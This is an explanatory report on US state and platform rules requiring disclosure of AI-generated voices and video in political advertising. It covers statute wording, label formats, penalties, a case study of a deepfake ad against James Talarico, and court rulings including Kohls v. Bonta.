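# Disclosure Rules for Synthetic Voices and Video in Political Persuasion

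## Synthetic voices and video in politics, and who can require a label

Disclosure rules for synthetic media require speakers to tell their audience that software made a voice, picture or video. In the United States, these rules come mostly from state legislatures, which took up the subject in 2019, and from the large online platforms. They mainly target campaign advertising. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle.

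Synthetic media is audio, images or video that software has generated or substantially altered, whether or not it fools anyone, so a computer-generated cartoon elephant qualifies. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* uses "deepfake" more broadly, for any AI media that realistically portrays something that never occurred, which would include an invented crowd with no identifiable person in it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, uses the narrower sense in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). A label is the notice that the audience sees or hears, which statutes often call a disclaimer.

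### How software copies a voice or a face

To clone a voice, the maker needs a recording of the person and a script. A text-to-speech model trained on a very large amount of other people's speech condenses the recording into a numerical summary of the speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm. It then predicts the sounds of the script in that voice, one short step at a time, and a decoder turns the predictions into an audio file. If the maker also supplies a transcript of the recording, the copy keeps more of the speaker's intonation.

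The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that its model can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The team trained the model on more than five million hours of speech and released it for anyone to download. Officeholders have hours of usable speech on the public record.

Making a synthetic video of a person used to take more source material. Ballotpedia quotes a 2020 description by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, in which the maker trains a neural network on hundreds or thousands of images, usually of faces. Current models are mostly trained in advance, so the user supplies a picture or clip of the person, plus a script or a description of the scene, and gets back a finished clip.

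Sound could still give such a clip away, because a voice cloned from a phone recording tends to sound like a phone recording even when the speaker appears on a stage. *HeyGen Voice* (HeyGen Research, 2026) addressed this by also giving the model the image, so that it takes the speaker's voice from the recording and the room's acoustics from the image. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), by other researchers, started from a model that generates video and soundtrack together from a text description, and made it speak in a chosen person's voice by adding one small layer and a fairly short round of further training.

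### Four uses that rules treat differently

Most state laws target media that fake an opponent's words or actions. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) describes an ad in a Republican primary in Kentucky that showed Representative Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. In a Texas state House race, The Texas Tribune found a video in which the challenger, Kat Wall, used voice clones and altered footage to present the incumbent, Angelia Orr, as an ally of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Statutes usually use the term "materially deceptive media" for realistic synthetic media that a reasonable person would believe is authentic.

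Candidates can also copy themselves. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York ran an ad in which AI versions of Cuomo worked as a subway conductor, a stockbroker, a stagehand and a window washer. A candidate could just as easily have a clone of their own voice read a script instead of recording it. Because the person depicted has agreed, rules against unauthorized copies do not apply, but rules that protect the audience still may. For phone calls in particular, the person who answers is the one whose consent matters.

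Most states exempt obvious satire. Few people would mistake a depiction of Jasmine Crockett and Donald Trump as quarrelling babies, or of the Texas Democrat James Talarico as a vampire called "Taxula", for news footage. Other cases are disputed. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a police complaint over ads from the incumbent, Dan Patrick. Goodwin called them illegal deepfakes, and Patrick's side called them obvious parodies, as Leggio (2026) reported in *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal*. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people take parody for the real thing because they scroll quickly and miss the clues. If Holan is right, whether satire counts as "obvious" depends heavily on which viewer the lawmaker has in mind.

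Routine production is probably the most common use of AI in political ads and certainly the hardest to see. In *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026), the Republican admaker Vinny Minchillo describes using AI to make a transition between two shots or to animate a still image. Synthetic voiceovers and backgrounds are also routine uses. All of these fall outside a rule limited to materially deceptive media, but within one that applies whenever an ad uses AI. In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill of roughly that breadth, covering ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the state Senate.

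But backgrounds can also mislead voters. One of Crockett's Senate ads ended with the candidate in front of a huge crowd. Axios reported as fact that Crockett had used AI to inflate it. The Texas Tribune, relying on Google's Gemini and on blurred faces in the picture, was less certain, and the campaign did not address the question. An inflated crowd would overstate a candidate's support even if nobody in the picture said anything false, and a statute that protects only identifiable people would not cover it.

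### The kinds of rule, and who can impose them

A label rule lets a sponsor run synthetic audio or video if it carries a notice. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, describes this as the most common type of state deepfake law and gives New Mexico and Mississippi as examples. Many statutes that read like bans are also label rules, because they forbid only unlabeled deepfakes.

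A prohibition forbids certain deepfakes even when they are labeled. Wiley's lawyers list Maryland and Texas as states with prohibitions. Bans that make no exception for labeled material are rare. In January 2026, Ballotpedia counted three states with such bans before elections.

Consent rules require permission from either the person depicted or the person called. Montana and Virginia require it from the person depicted, and a candidate imitated with AI can sue much as a trademark or copyright owner would. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main federal law on automated calls, a caller generally needs the consent of the person called before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone.

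Technical marking puts the notice in the file. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made or edited. A watermark is a signal embedded in the sound or picture that software can detect. Colorado and Washington require a metadata tag in addition to the label that viewers see. Voters will not normally see the tag, so it helps them only if a platform or fact-checker reads it and passes the information on.

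States have the widest choice because they can adopt any of these rules within the limits of the First Amendment. By June 2026, more than 30 had some law that applied to AI in political advertising. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers campaign-finance law for presidential and congressional races, including the notices of who paid for an ad, so it is the natural agency to require a federal label. The Wesleyan Media Project noted in September 2026 that no federal mandate requires a disclaimer on political ads that use AI.

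The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and regulates telephone calls. Its strongest authority over synthetic voices comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The commission has treated AI voices as artificial voices under that act since early 2024, shortly after a robocall using a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. It has no comparable power over a video that a campaign posts online.

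Platforms can require labels. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all have disclosure rules for political ads, and YouTube attached an "Altered or synthetic content" notice to the baby video of Crockett and Trump. Because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies, a platform can demand a label or remove an unlabeled item where a state might lose in court, but it can also drop the policy at any time.

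### From the rule to the voter: one ad in Texas

Several steps separate a disclosure rule from its effect on a voter's opinion. The rule has to cover the ad and survive any court challenge. Someone has to attach the label, and someone has to enforce the rule if the sponsor leaves the label off. The audience then has to notice the label and judge the ad differently because of it. If any step fails, the voter may hold roughly the same opinion as they would have without the rule.

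In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an 85-second online video attacking Talarico, by then the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. A lifelike fake of Talarico in a blazer faces the camera and reads out old social media posts. The posts are real, but the reading is fabricated, as are the remarks between posts, such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" Daniel Dale of CNN reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that he found no evidence Talarico had ever made those remarks. In its press release, the NRSC described the video as Talarico "reading his own words", above a transcript that includes the invented remarks.

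Texas law did not cover the ad when it came out in March. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, passed in 2019, makes it an offense to create a deepfake video with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election and to cause its publication within 30 days of an election. The general election was more than seven months away, and the primary runoff was not until late May. The act also applies only to video "created with the intent to deceive", and a sponsor who labels an ad can deny that intent. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reported that the ban reaches only state races, but the wording of the offense refers simply to "a candidate" and "an election", so any such limit must come from elsewhere in the law. Texas also had no labeling rule, since the 2025 bill had died.

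No rule applied, so courts had nothing to review. The ad would have made an awkward test case, because most of its words were the candidate's own and a narrator introduced it as a "dramatic reading", which gives the sponsor some basis for a satire defense. Courts have struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire.

The NRSC labeled its video anyway, keeping the words "AI GENERATED" on screen for almost all of it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told CNN that campaigns seem to be moving from covert use of synthetic media to open use that they disclose to viewers. That is a plausible reading of this ad, but it fits the season as a whole less well. In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity put six figures behind a 15-second spot of Talarico singing in a dress, with no label.

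Viewers may have missed the NRSC's label. It sat in a bottom corner, legible for about three seconds near the start, then smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the fake Talarico talked, then larger again for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in digital forensics, missed it on first viewing. His experience alone doesn't show how many others missed it, but most viewers would have been paying less attention than he was. Other sponsors in Texas waited longer to disclose AI. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, put a notice on a later ad that appeared only at the 20-second mark, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. Wall's narrator mentioned AI at the very end.

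Even a viewer who read the label would learn only that software had made some or all of the video, not which words were Talarico's. The viewer could wrongly conclude that the posts were fake or that the asides were real. Farid went further, objecting that watching a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from seeing them in print, even when every post is genuine, and a two-word label does little about that. The NRSC's side saw no problem, and a person familiar with its thinking told CNN that the committee had only visualized real words for voters.

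The question of enforcement never arose because neither Texas nor the federal government required the label. In most states that do require one, the depicted candidate can sue the sponsor to get the ad taken down. California lets anyone sue, and in Maryland only the state can enforce the requirement. Who can enforce it also affects whether a label appears at all, since a sponsor who expects no complaint, or expects one to succeed only after the election, has little reason to put a notice where people will see it.

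## What state election deepfake laws require

Texas, whose law did not cover the Talarico video, was the first state with an election deepfake law. When it took effect in September 2019, Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019) reported that no other state had made it a crime to produce and distribute political deepfake videos. California passed its own law that October, but no other state did so for more than three years. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a consumer advocacy group's list of bills, dates the Minnesota and Washington laws to May 2023 and Michigan's to that November.

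Fifteen more states followed in 2024, when legislators feared a flood of AI fakes in the presidential campaign. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from a think tank that favors limited government, found little evidence that AI had affected the campaign on that scale. Legislators still introduced more bills, and in the five states where these had moved furthest by early 2025, they cast 83 percent of their votes in favor. By April 2025, 23 states had laws, according to Kuckuk (2025) of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers. Montana, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island passed laws later that year, and Vermont, Maine, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana did so in the first half of 2026. Louisiana's legislature had passed two bills in 2024, but the governor vetoed both.

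By June 2026 the NCSL counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reported that only 29 had laws in effect, because courts had struck down those of California and Hawaii. Public Citizen lists enacted bills in 32 states, excluding Massachusetts, whose November 2024 law expired the following February. The two organizations probably disagree about whether some broader impersonation law counts as an election law.

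### Three bans and 28 label rules

In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, explained that 28 of the 31 states counted by the NCSL required a label. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, also lists Oregon as having a ban.

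The text of the Oregon law settles the disagreement in the NCSL's favor. Under the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024), a campaign communication with synthetic media "must include a disclosure" that someone has manipulated the image or recording. The act does not ban synthetic media, so a sponsor who adds the notice has complied.

The three bans differ in strictness. The Texas ban requires an "intent to deceive", so a label can help a sponsor there. The Minnesota and Maryland bans have no such phrase and no exception for labeled material. A label could still matter indirectly in those states, because both laws cover only fakes that an ordinary person would take for real. A sponsor could argue that nobody would mistake a video with a large notice across it for a genuine recording. Langehennig reads the Maryland law to mean that a label would not by itself make a fake lawful, which leaves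 room for that argument but does not show that it would work.

Courts ruled against two California laws: AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which put duties on platforms. A third, AB 2355, requires political committees to put a notice on ads that AI generated or substantially altered. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists AB 2355 as effective from January 1, 2025. It describes the rulings on the other two laws but reports none against AB 2355, so the law appears still to apply. If so, the count of states with a working label rule should be 30, not 29.

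California and Hawaii have also turned to laws that are not specific to elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images, took effect on August 3, 2026. That summer, Hawaii banned the use of deepfakes in advertising without the subject's consent.

### Which media, and whose voice or face

The Texas offense covers only video. The current wording, which the National Law Review reproduces, refers to a "deep fake video" that appears to show a real person performing an action that never took place. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556* would have widened the offense to artificially generated media, including images and audio, but it failed in June 2025, so the offense still does not cover a voice clone on the radio or over the phone.

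Later laws usually include sound. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) covers images, video, audio and combinations of them. Generative AI must have created or modified the material enough to change what a reasonable person would take from it, and the result must falsely appear authentic and depict someone saying or doing something they did not. These conditions exclude routine production work and clips slowed down or re-cut with ordinary editing software, even if the clips are misleading.

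New York's definition is much wider. Its election law (New York State Senate, *Political communication*) covers realistic media, made with any software or other technological means, that depict "a scenario that did not actually occur" or one that someone has altered significantly. Because the definition refers to a scenario and not to a person's words or acts, it seems to include an AI-inflated crowd like the one in Jasmine Crockett's ad. But only a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the material can sue, so if a candidate inflates their own crowd, a rival who isn't shown has no claim under that provision.

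Two other laws seem designed for altered footage. Oregon's covers a recording only if it leaves a materially different impression from the "unaltered, original version", and a clip generated entirely by a model has no original version. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026) requires a notice on an ad that falsely appears to be an authentic record of a candidate's speech or conduct and also appears to "replace an individual's likeness" with the candidate's. The second condition describes a face swap well, but it fits a fully generated video less well because such a video replaces nobody. A judge might read both laws broadly to serve their obvious purpose, but a defendant's lawyer would first argue from those phrases that fully generated clips aren't covered.

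The laws also differ in whose depictions they cover. Colorado's law covers candidates for federal, state and local office, and sitting officeholders whether or not they are running again. The Colorado Department of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document* adds judges who face a vote on whether to keep their seats. Louisiana's ad rule covers candidates and elected officials subject to recall, but Langehennig notes that it leaves out candidates for federal office, so a fake of a candidate for Congress needs no notice. Minnesota's ban covers a fake of any individual if the person spreading it intends to injure a candidate or influence an election, so it could apply to a fabricated endorsement by a singer.

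Consent matters in only some states. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* lists lack of consent by the depicted person as an element of the crime, so a candidate may use a clone of their own voice. Colorado's law has no such condition. Taken literally, it would require a candidate who used a clone to read their own script to tell the audience that the recording was not authentic.

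### State of mind and the calendar

A person who shares a fake in good faith does not usually break these laws. Colorado's duty applies to someone who knows that the candidate did not say or do what the material shows, or who recklessly disregards that fact, which roughly means going ahead despite serious reason for doubt. New York's labeling duty requires "actual knowledge", but its provision on lawsuits is looser, covering someone who "knew or should have known".

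The bans require a purpose as well as knowledge. Minnesota requires intent to injure a candidate or influence the election result. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* (2026) has the most requirements. First, someone must knowingly or recklessly make, use or pass on a deepfake in order to convey "materially false information". They must also intend one of several things, such as influencing how someone votes, misrepresenting election procedures or affecting whether someone signs a petition. Finally, the deepfake must cause, or be meant to cause, "harm to a voter, potential voter, or petition". The act does not define harm or mention harm to the candidate, who would be the obvious victim of a fake confession. A prosecutor would have to argue that deceiving people about a candidate harms them as voters, which the act does not make clear.

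Most of the laws with time limits apply during the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState. Kentucky's window is 45 days, according to R Street. Colorado's covers the 60 days before a primary and the 90 before a general election, so its window for the November 3, 2026, election opened on August 5. The state's guidance says the rule also covers older material that is still circulating during the window. A sponsor who posted an unlabeled fake in March and left it online would presumably have to label it or take it down by August 5.

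Minnesota and Montana tie their windows to when people can vote. Minnesota's ban begins when absentee voting opens and also covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. The Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) sets the limit at 60 days from the "initiation of voting". This makes sense where many people vote early, because a window counted only from election day can leave the first voters with less protection.

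New York, Oregon and Maryland do not limit their rules to a set number of days before an election. Louisiana's ad rule does not either, but it covers only ads that expressly support or oppose someone, or that could not reasonably be read as anything but an appeal for votes. The closeness of the election is a factor in that second test. A year-round rule covers early attack ads but also restricts speech for more of the year.

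### Makers, sponsors, stations and platforms

State laws differ on who is responsible for a synthetic ad, which may pass from a consultant to a campaign, then to a station or website, and finally to people who share it. Colorado requires disclosure from whoever distributes the material to voters and exempts the company that supplied the AI tool. Maryland's ban covers creators as well as distributors. Minnesota's includes anyone who enters into an agreement to spread a deepfake, including a sponsor who pays someone else to do it. In Texas, the offense requires both creating the video and causing its publication, so a person who only shares someone else's fake has not committed it.

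Montana's rule applies to a person or organization "working in an official election capacity". This covers campaigns, parties and committees, but probably not anonymous users with no role in the election, who could be the source of much deceptive material. Colorado's rule applies to any person, so an ordinary voter who knowingly reposts an unlabeled fake of a candidate in October has the same duty as the campaign that paid for it.

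Platforms are largely protected from liability in every state because Section 230, a federal law, would override any state law that treated them as the speaker of what their users post. Oregon, Colorado and Maryland wrote this protection into their acts. New York also exempted a website or newspaper that is the first to carry someone else's material.

States vary more in how they treat broadcasters. Colorado exempts any station that is paid to air the ad. New York exempts a paid station only if it has its own disclaimer requirements that are consistent with the law and gave them to the buyer. Maryland expects a paid broadcaster to have made a good-faith effort to check that the item is not a deceptive deepfake. Minnesota's ban exempts stations only when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's ad.

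Colorado, New York, Oregon and Maryland also exempt news coverage, usually if the broadcaster makes clear that the clip's authenticity is in question. A reporter can therefore show a fake to debunk it. The same four states exempt satire and parody without defining either. Minnesota's ban has no exception for news or satire. A parody is legal there only if it is so unrealistic that a reasonable person would not believe it, and a news program that plays a convincing fake has to rely on having no intent to sway the election.

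### What the label must look and sound like

Colorado has some of the most detailed label rules. The notice must state that the item "has been edited" and that what it shows "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In print or on screen, the lettering must be "no smaller than the largest font size of other text". If there is no other text, the notice must be easy for an average viewer to read.

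New York requires the sentence "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" as needed. The lettering must be easy to read, no smaller than the other text, and in the same language as the ad. In California, committees must use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Oregon requires a statement that the material has been manipulated but sets no wording or size, leaving any detail to rules the secretary of state may adopt.

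The NRSC's "AI GENERATED" notice on the Talarico video would not have satisfied Colorado's or New York's law, because each requires a specific sentence. Neither law sets how long an on-screen notice must last, though Colorado's requires the notice to meet any federal broadcasting requirements on size, duration and placement. A sponsor might therefore comply by showing the required sentence in large type for a second or two, although a judge could well find that inadequate.

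For audio, Colorado and New York require the sponsor to have the notice read at the beginning and the end. In recordings longer than two minutes, it must also be read at least once a minute in Colorado and once every two minutes in New York. Colorado requires the reader to use "the same pitch, speed, language, and volume" as most of the recording, which rules out a rapid mumble.

These disclosures take up very different amounts of time in a radio ad. Colorado's 18-word sentence takes about seven seconds to read at an ordinary pace of roughly 150 words a minute, so the two readings use 14 seconds of a 30-second spot. New York's five words take two seconds, or four for both readings. A Colorado campaign might reasonably decide that a cloned voice is not worth nearly half its airtime. The label rule could then work much like a ban on cloned voices in short audio ads, but not in longer ads or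 videos.

Colorado's metadata tag must contain the disclosure statement, the name of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of creation. As far as technically feasible, the notice and the metadata must be hard for later users to remove. Radio listeners don't see the tag because they never receive the file. Utah also requires details such as who created the deepfake and how, according to the Axios report on uneven protections.

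Louisiana has a separate rule for phone calls. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026) requires a campaign call that uses AI to produce a public figure's voice to disclose this clearly at the beginning. Public figures include not only candidates but also famous people who give paid speeches, and even a person "who is not a household name" but is at the center of a public controversy. The rule has no exception for consent, so a candidate who phones voters with a clone of their own voice must disclose it too.

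The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), the official summary, describes the rule as covering calls that expressly advocate support for or opposition to a candidate, an official or a ballot proposition. The rule might therefore not cover a call like the fake Biden robocall of 2024, which only told people not to vote.

### Who can act, and the penalties on paper

Montana enforces its act through civil suits, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. A candidate can sue for an order stopping the ad and, under the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025), for actual and punitive damages. A complaint can also go to the commissioner of political practices, the state's election regulator, who can impose a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation, according to R Street. Under the Montana Legislature's *Penalties* (2025), a second finding by the commissioner must go to the county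 attorney as a misdemeanor case, with up to six months in jail and a $500 fine. After a third violation, the case can become a felony with up to two years in prison.

Other states use one or two of these routes, and the sums vary a good deal:

| Law | Who can act | Penalty on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Prosecutors | Class A misdemeanor: up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both |
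| Minnesota | Prosecutors; the attorney general, local government attorneys, the depicted person or an injured candidate can seek a court order | Usually up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both; up to five years and $10,000 for a repeat within five years; a convicted state or local candidate forfeits the nomination or office |
| Maryland | The state | Up to five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both |
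| Louisiana, ads | Prosecutors | Up to two years in prison, a $2,000 fine, or both |
| Louisiana, calls | Board of Ethics | Civil fine of up to $2,500, then up to $5,000 |
| Colorado | Anyone can file a complaint; the depicted candidate can sue | At least $100 if nobody paid to promote the material, otherwise at least 10 percent of the spending; damages in a lawsuit |
| New York | The depicted candidate | A court order and legal costs |
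| Oregon | Secretary of state, or the attorney general in some cases | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Montana | The depicted candidate, the commissioner or prosecutors | From a civil penalty to two years in prison, as above |

Louisiana's act allows prison as well as a $2,000 fine. It limits the criminal penalty to violators who intended to injure a candidate's or official's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Axios' *Political campaigns will need to disclose deepfakes* (2026) mentioned only the fine when the ad rule took effect on August 1, 2026.

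Colorado is the only state in the table whose penalty rises with the amount spent on the ad. A sponsor who spends $1 million on an unlabeled deepfake there faces a penalty of at least $100,000, ten times Oregon's maximum for the same ad. A fixed fine of a few thousand dollars adds little to a well-funded committee's media budget. Jail is a more serious penalty, but it requires a prosecutor willing to bring the case and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

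A court order issued before the vote can help a candidate more than a fine. New York gives suits seeking such orders priority on the court's calendar. The judge must grant early relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win the suit and a remedy is possible in time for the election. Both New York and Colorado require "clear and convincing evidence" of the violation itself, a higher standard than in most civil cases. In Oregon, the depicted candidate cannot sue under the act and depends on the state to seek an order.

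Maryland's State Administrator of Elections must publish a correction after a credible report of false information about voting rights, election results, or how, when or where to vote. The administrator can also seek a court order to have the material removed, though not against an online service for what someone else posted there. These powers would cover a deepfake of a governor announcing the wrong election date, but not one of the governor confessing to bribery, because the confession contains nothing about voting.

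R Street objects to all of these approaches because they require courts and regulators to decide what is true in a political campaign. That overstates the problem for most label rules. A Colorado judge has to decide whether a candidate said the words in a recording, which is usually a matter of record, but not whether the ad's message is fair. The objection is stronger against Maryland's "materially false information" test and any law that requires a judge to distinguish satire from deception.

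### One radio ad under five laws

In 2026 Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, used an AI imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice in a radio ad. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that the ad appeared on Instagram. Massachusetts had no election deepfake law that year. The state House passed two bills almost unanimously in February, one to ban maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election and the other to require labels on AI-generated political ads. Both were still waiting in the Senate in late August.

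Suppose the same ad had run in five other states, each time against a governor seeking re-election. Assume the clone was convincing, the ad carried no AI notice, and the sponsor wanted to win votes and knew the governor had never said the words.

| State | Would the law reach the ad? | What notice would the sponsor need? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Not on radio, since the offense covers only video; arguable on Instagram in the last 30 days | None on radio | Prosecutors, if the online version counts as a video |
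| Colorado | Yes, within 60 days of the primary or 90 days of the general election | The 18-word sentence at the start and end, plus metadata | Anyone by complaint; the governor by lawsuit |
| New York | Yes, at any time of year | "This audio has been manipulated", at the start and end | The governor by lawsuit |
| Louisiana | Doubtful on radio; yes if the campaign played it in phone calls urging a vote | A clear AI notice, at the beginning in a call | Prosecutors for ads; Board of Ethics for calls |
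| Maryland | Possibly, at any time of year, if the state could show actual or intended harm to a voter | No notice would guarantee that the ad was lawful | The state |

The Texas result depends on the medium. A radio spot contains no video, but an Instagram post needs a picture with the sound. If the picture were a still photograph of the governor, a prosecutor would have to argue that the post was a video showing a real person "performing an action", and that speaking counted as the action.

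Whether Louisiana's rule covers altered audio depends on whether a voice is part of a person's "likeness". The legislature's findings at the start of the act list "image, likeness, or voice" separately, which suggests that it is not. But the law firm Phelps Dunbar summarizes the rule as covering altered audio, and the same findings show that legislators were worried about cloned voices. Because breaking the rule can be a crime, a court would probably resolve the ambiguity in the sponsor's favor. The rule for phone calls avoids this ambiguity because it refers to a public figure's voice.

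In Colorado and New York, the sponsor's best defense would be parody. If an ad had a governor cheerfully list their own failures, many listeners might think it an obvious joke, even in a perfect copy of the governor's voice. Neither legislature indicated whether the joke has to be clear to the average listener or only to an attentive one, and a radio ad has no absurd picture to make it clear.

The sponsor could also avoid the problem by hiring a good impressionist. Colorado's act exempts material that depends on a person's ability to impersonate the candidate, as do Oregon's and Minnesota's. The definitions in New York, Louisiana and Maryland require the use of AI or other technology, so they probably don't cover a human imitation. The listener could be just as convinced that the governor had said the words, but none of these states' deepfake laws would clearly require a notice.

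## Court rulings on state deepfake laws

Sponsors who don't want to carry these notices can also ask a court to block the law. By December 2026, challengers had won in federal courts in California, Hawaii and Montana but not in Minnesota, where the state's ban remains in force. Most of the challengers were satirists or critics of politicians. None of the cases involved the fake that legislators usually warn about, a convincing false confession released days before a vote.

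### Strict and exacting scrutiny

Judges test speech laws at different levels of strictness, and the level they choose often decides the case. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that single out speech for its topic or message. The state must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass, because the state has to show that less restrictive methods would fail, not just that they would be less convenient.

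Courts apply exacting scrutiny, the easier test, to campaign-finance disclosure rules. It requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a rule that sponsors of certain television ads must identify themselves. Some of the ads lasted only ten seconds, and the written notice had to stay on screen for at least four seconds.

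Other precedents treat a compulsory notice as compelled speech, meaning words the government forces a speaker to say. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past gifts had reached charities, even though the required statement was true.

States defending AI label requirements rely on *Citizens United* because a label, like a sponsor's name, gives voters a fact about an election ad without changing the rest of the ad. Challengers rely on *Riley* because a label, like the fundraisers' statement in that case, makes speakers open with something that undercuts their own message.

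### California: Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr. Reagan", made a parody campaign ad in 2024 with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He sued California over AB 2839, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California, temporarily blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

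AB 2839 was mostly a ban. It prohibited realistic fakes of candidates and elected officials that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

Mendez found that the law discriminated by content because it applied only to speech about elections. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it banned fakes that damaged a candidate but allowed ones that flattered the candidate. Finally, it discriminated by speaker, since broadcasters and candidates who faked themselves could publish with a label, while most other people could not publish unless the item was satire. Both sides agreed that such a law had to pass at least strict scrutiny.

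California argued that AB 2839 resembled the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm. Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a fake sue, even over a repost. Mendez thought this would invite malicious lawsuits and let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar".

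Mendez agreed with California on one important point, that the state had a compelling interest in protecting its elections from deepfakes. He cited the fake Biden robocall and expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters or keep them from voting.

The law failed because Mendez saw less restrictive ways to serve that interest. Public figures can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The legislature could have limited the law to fakes that caused voter interference or intimidation, to provable falsehoods about when and how to vote, or to suits by candidates harmed by a fake. The state could also pay for public education or answer falsehoods with its own speech. The challengers' expert cited two fact-checking tools already in use on the social network X, the crowd-written Community Notes and the chatbot Grok. California's expert replied that deepfakes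 spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez held that the state had not shown the alternatives would fail.

Part of that reasoning is weak. X runs both tools the expert named and can withdraw them at any time, so a state can't count on them. A defamation suit will rarely finish before the election. But Mendez did not need to find that counter-speech works, because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state.

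Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who is watching. A satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the case.

### The label on satire and the audio-only rule

AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a notice that someone had manipulated the media "for purposes of satire or parody". California argued that this was an ordinary disclosure rule subject to exacting scrutiny. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, partly because satire has little in common with campaign finance. He wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". The required text size also meant that the notice would fill the whole screen in many videos.

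Mendez also wrote, more broadly, that transparency laws that compel speech trigger strict scrutiny even in the campaign-finance context. That is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*, which applied exacting scrutiny, an easier test, to notices on election ads. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from his court, also applied exacting scrutiny in 2023 when it declined to block a San Francisco rule requiring committees to name major donors in their ads. A higher court could well agree that the satire label was unlawful without accepting Mendez's broader statement.

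AB 2839 also had a separate notice rule for audio-only recordings. In October 2024 Mendez suggested that this rule might survive without the rest. In August 2025 he struck it down too, because it was in the part of the law about candidates who make deepfakes of themselves. On its own, it would have required a label from a candidate who cloned their own voice but not from an opponent who cloned it to deceive people. Mendez similarly objected to the satire label because it would have burdened jokes while leaving material meant to deceive unlabeled.

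Mendez objected that these provisions singled out certain speakers "rather than broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled". This could suggest that a general labeling rule would stand a better chance, but he was not ruling on one and did not say that it would be upheld.

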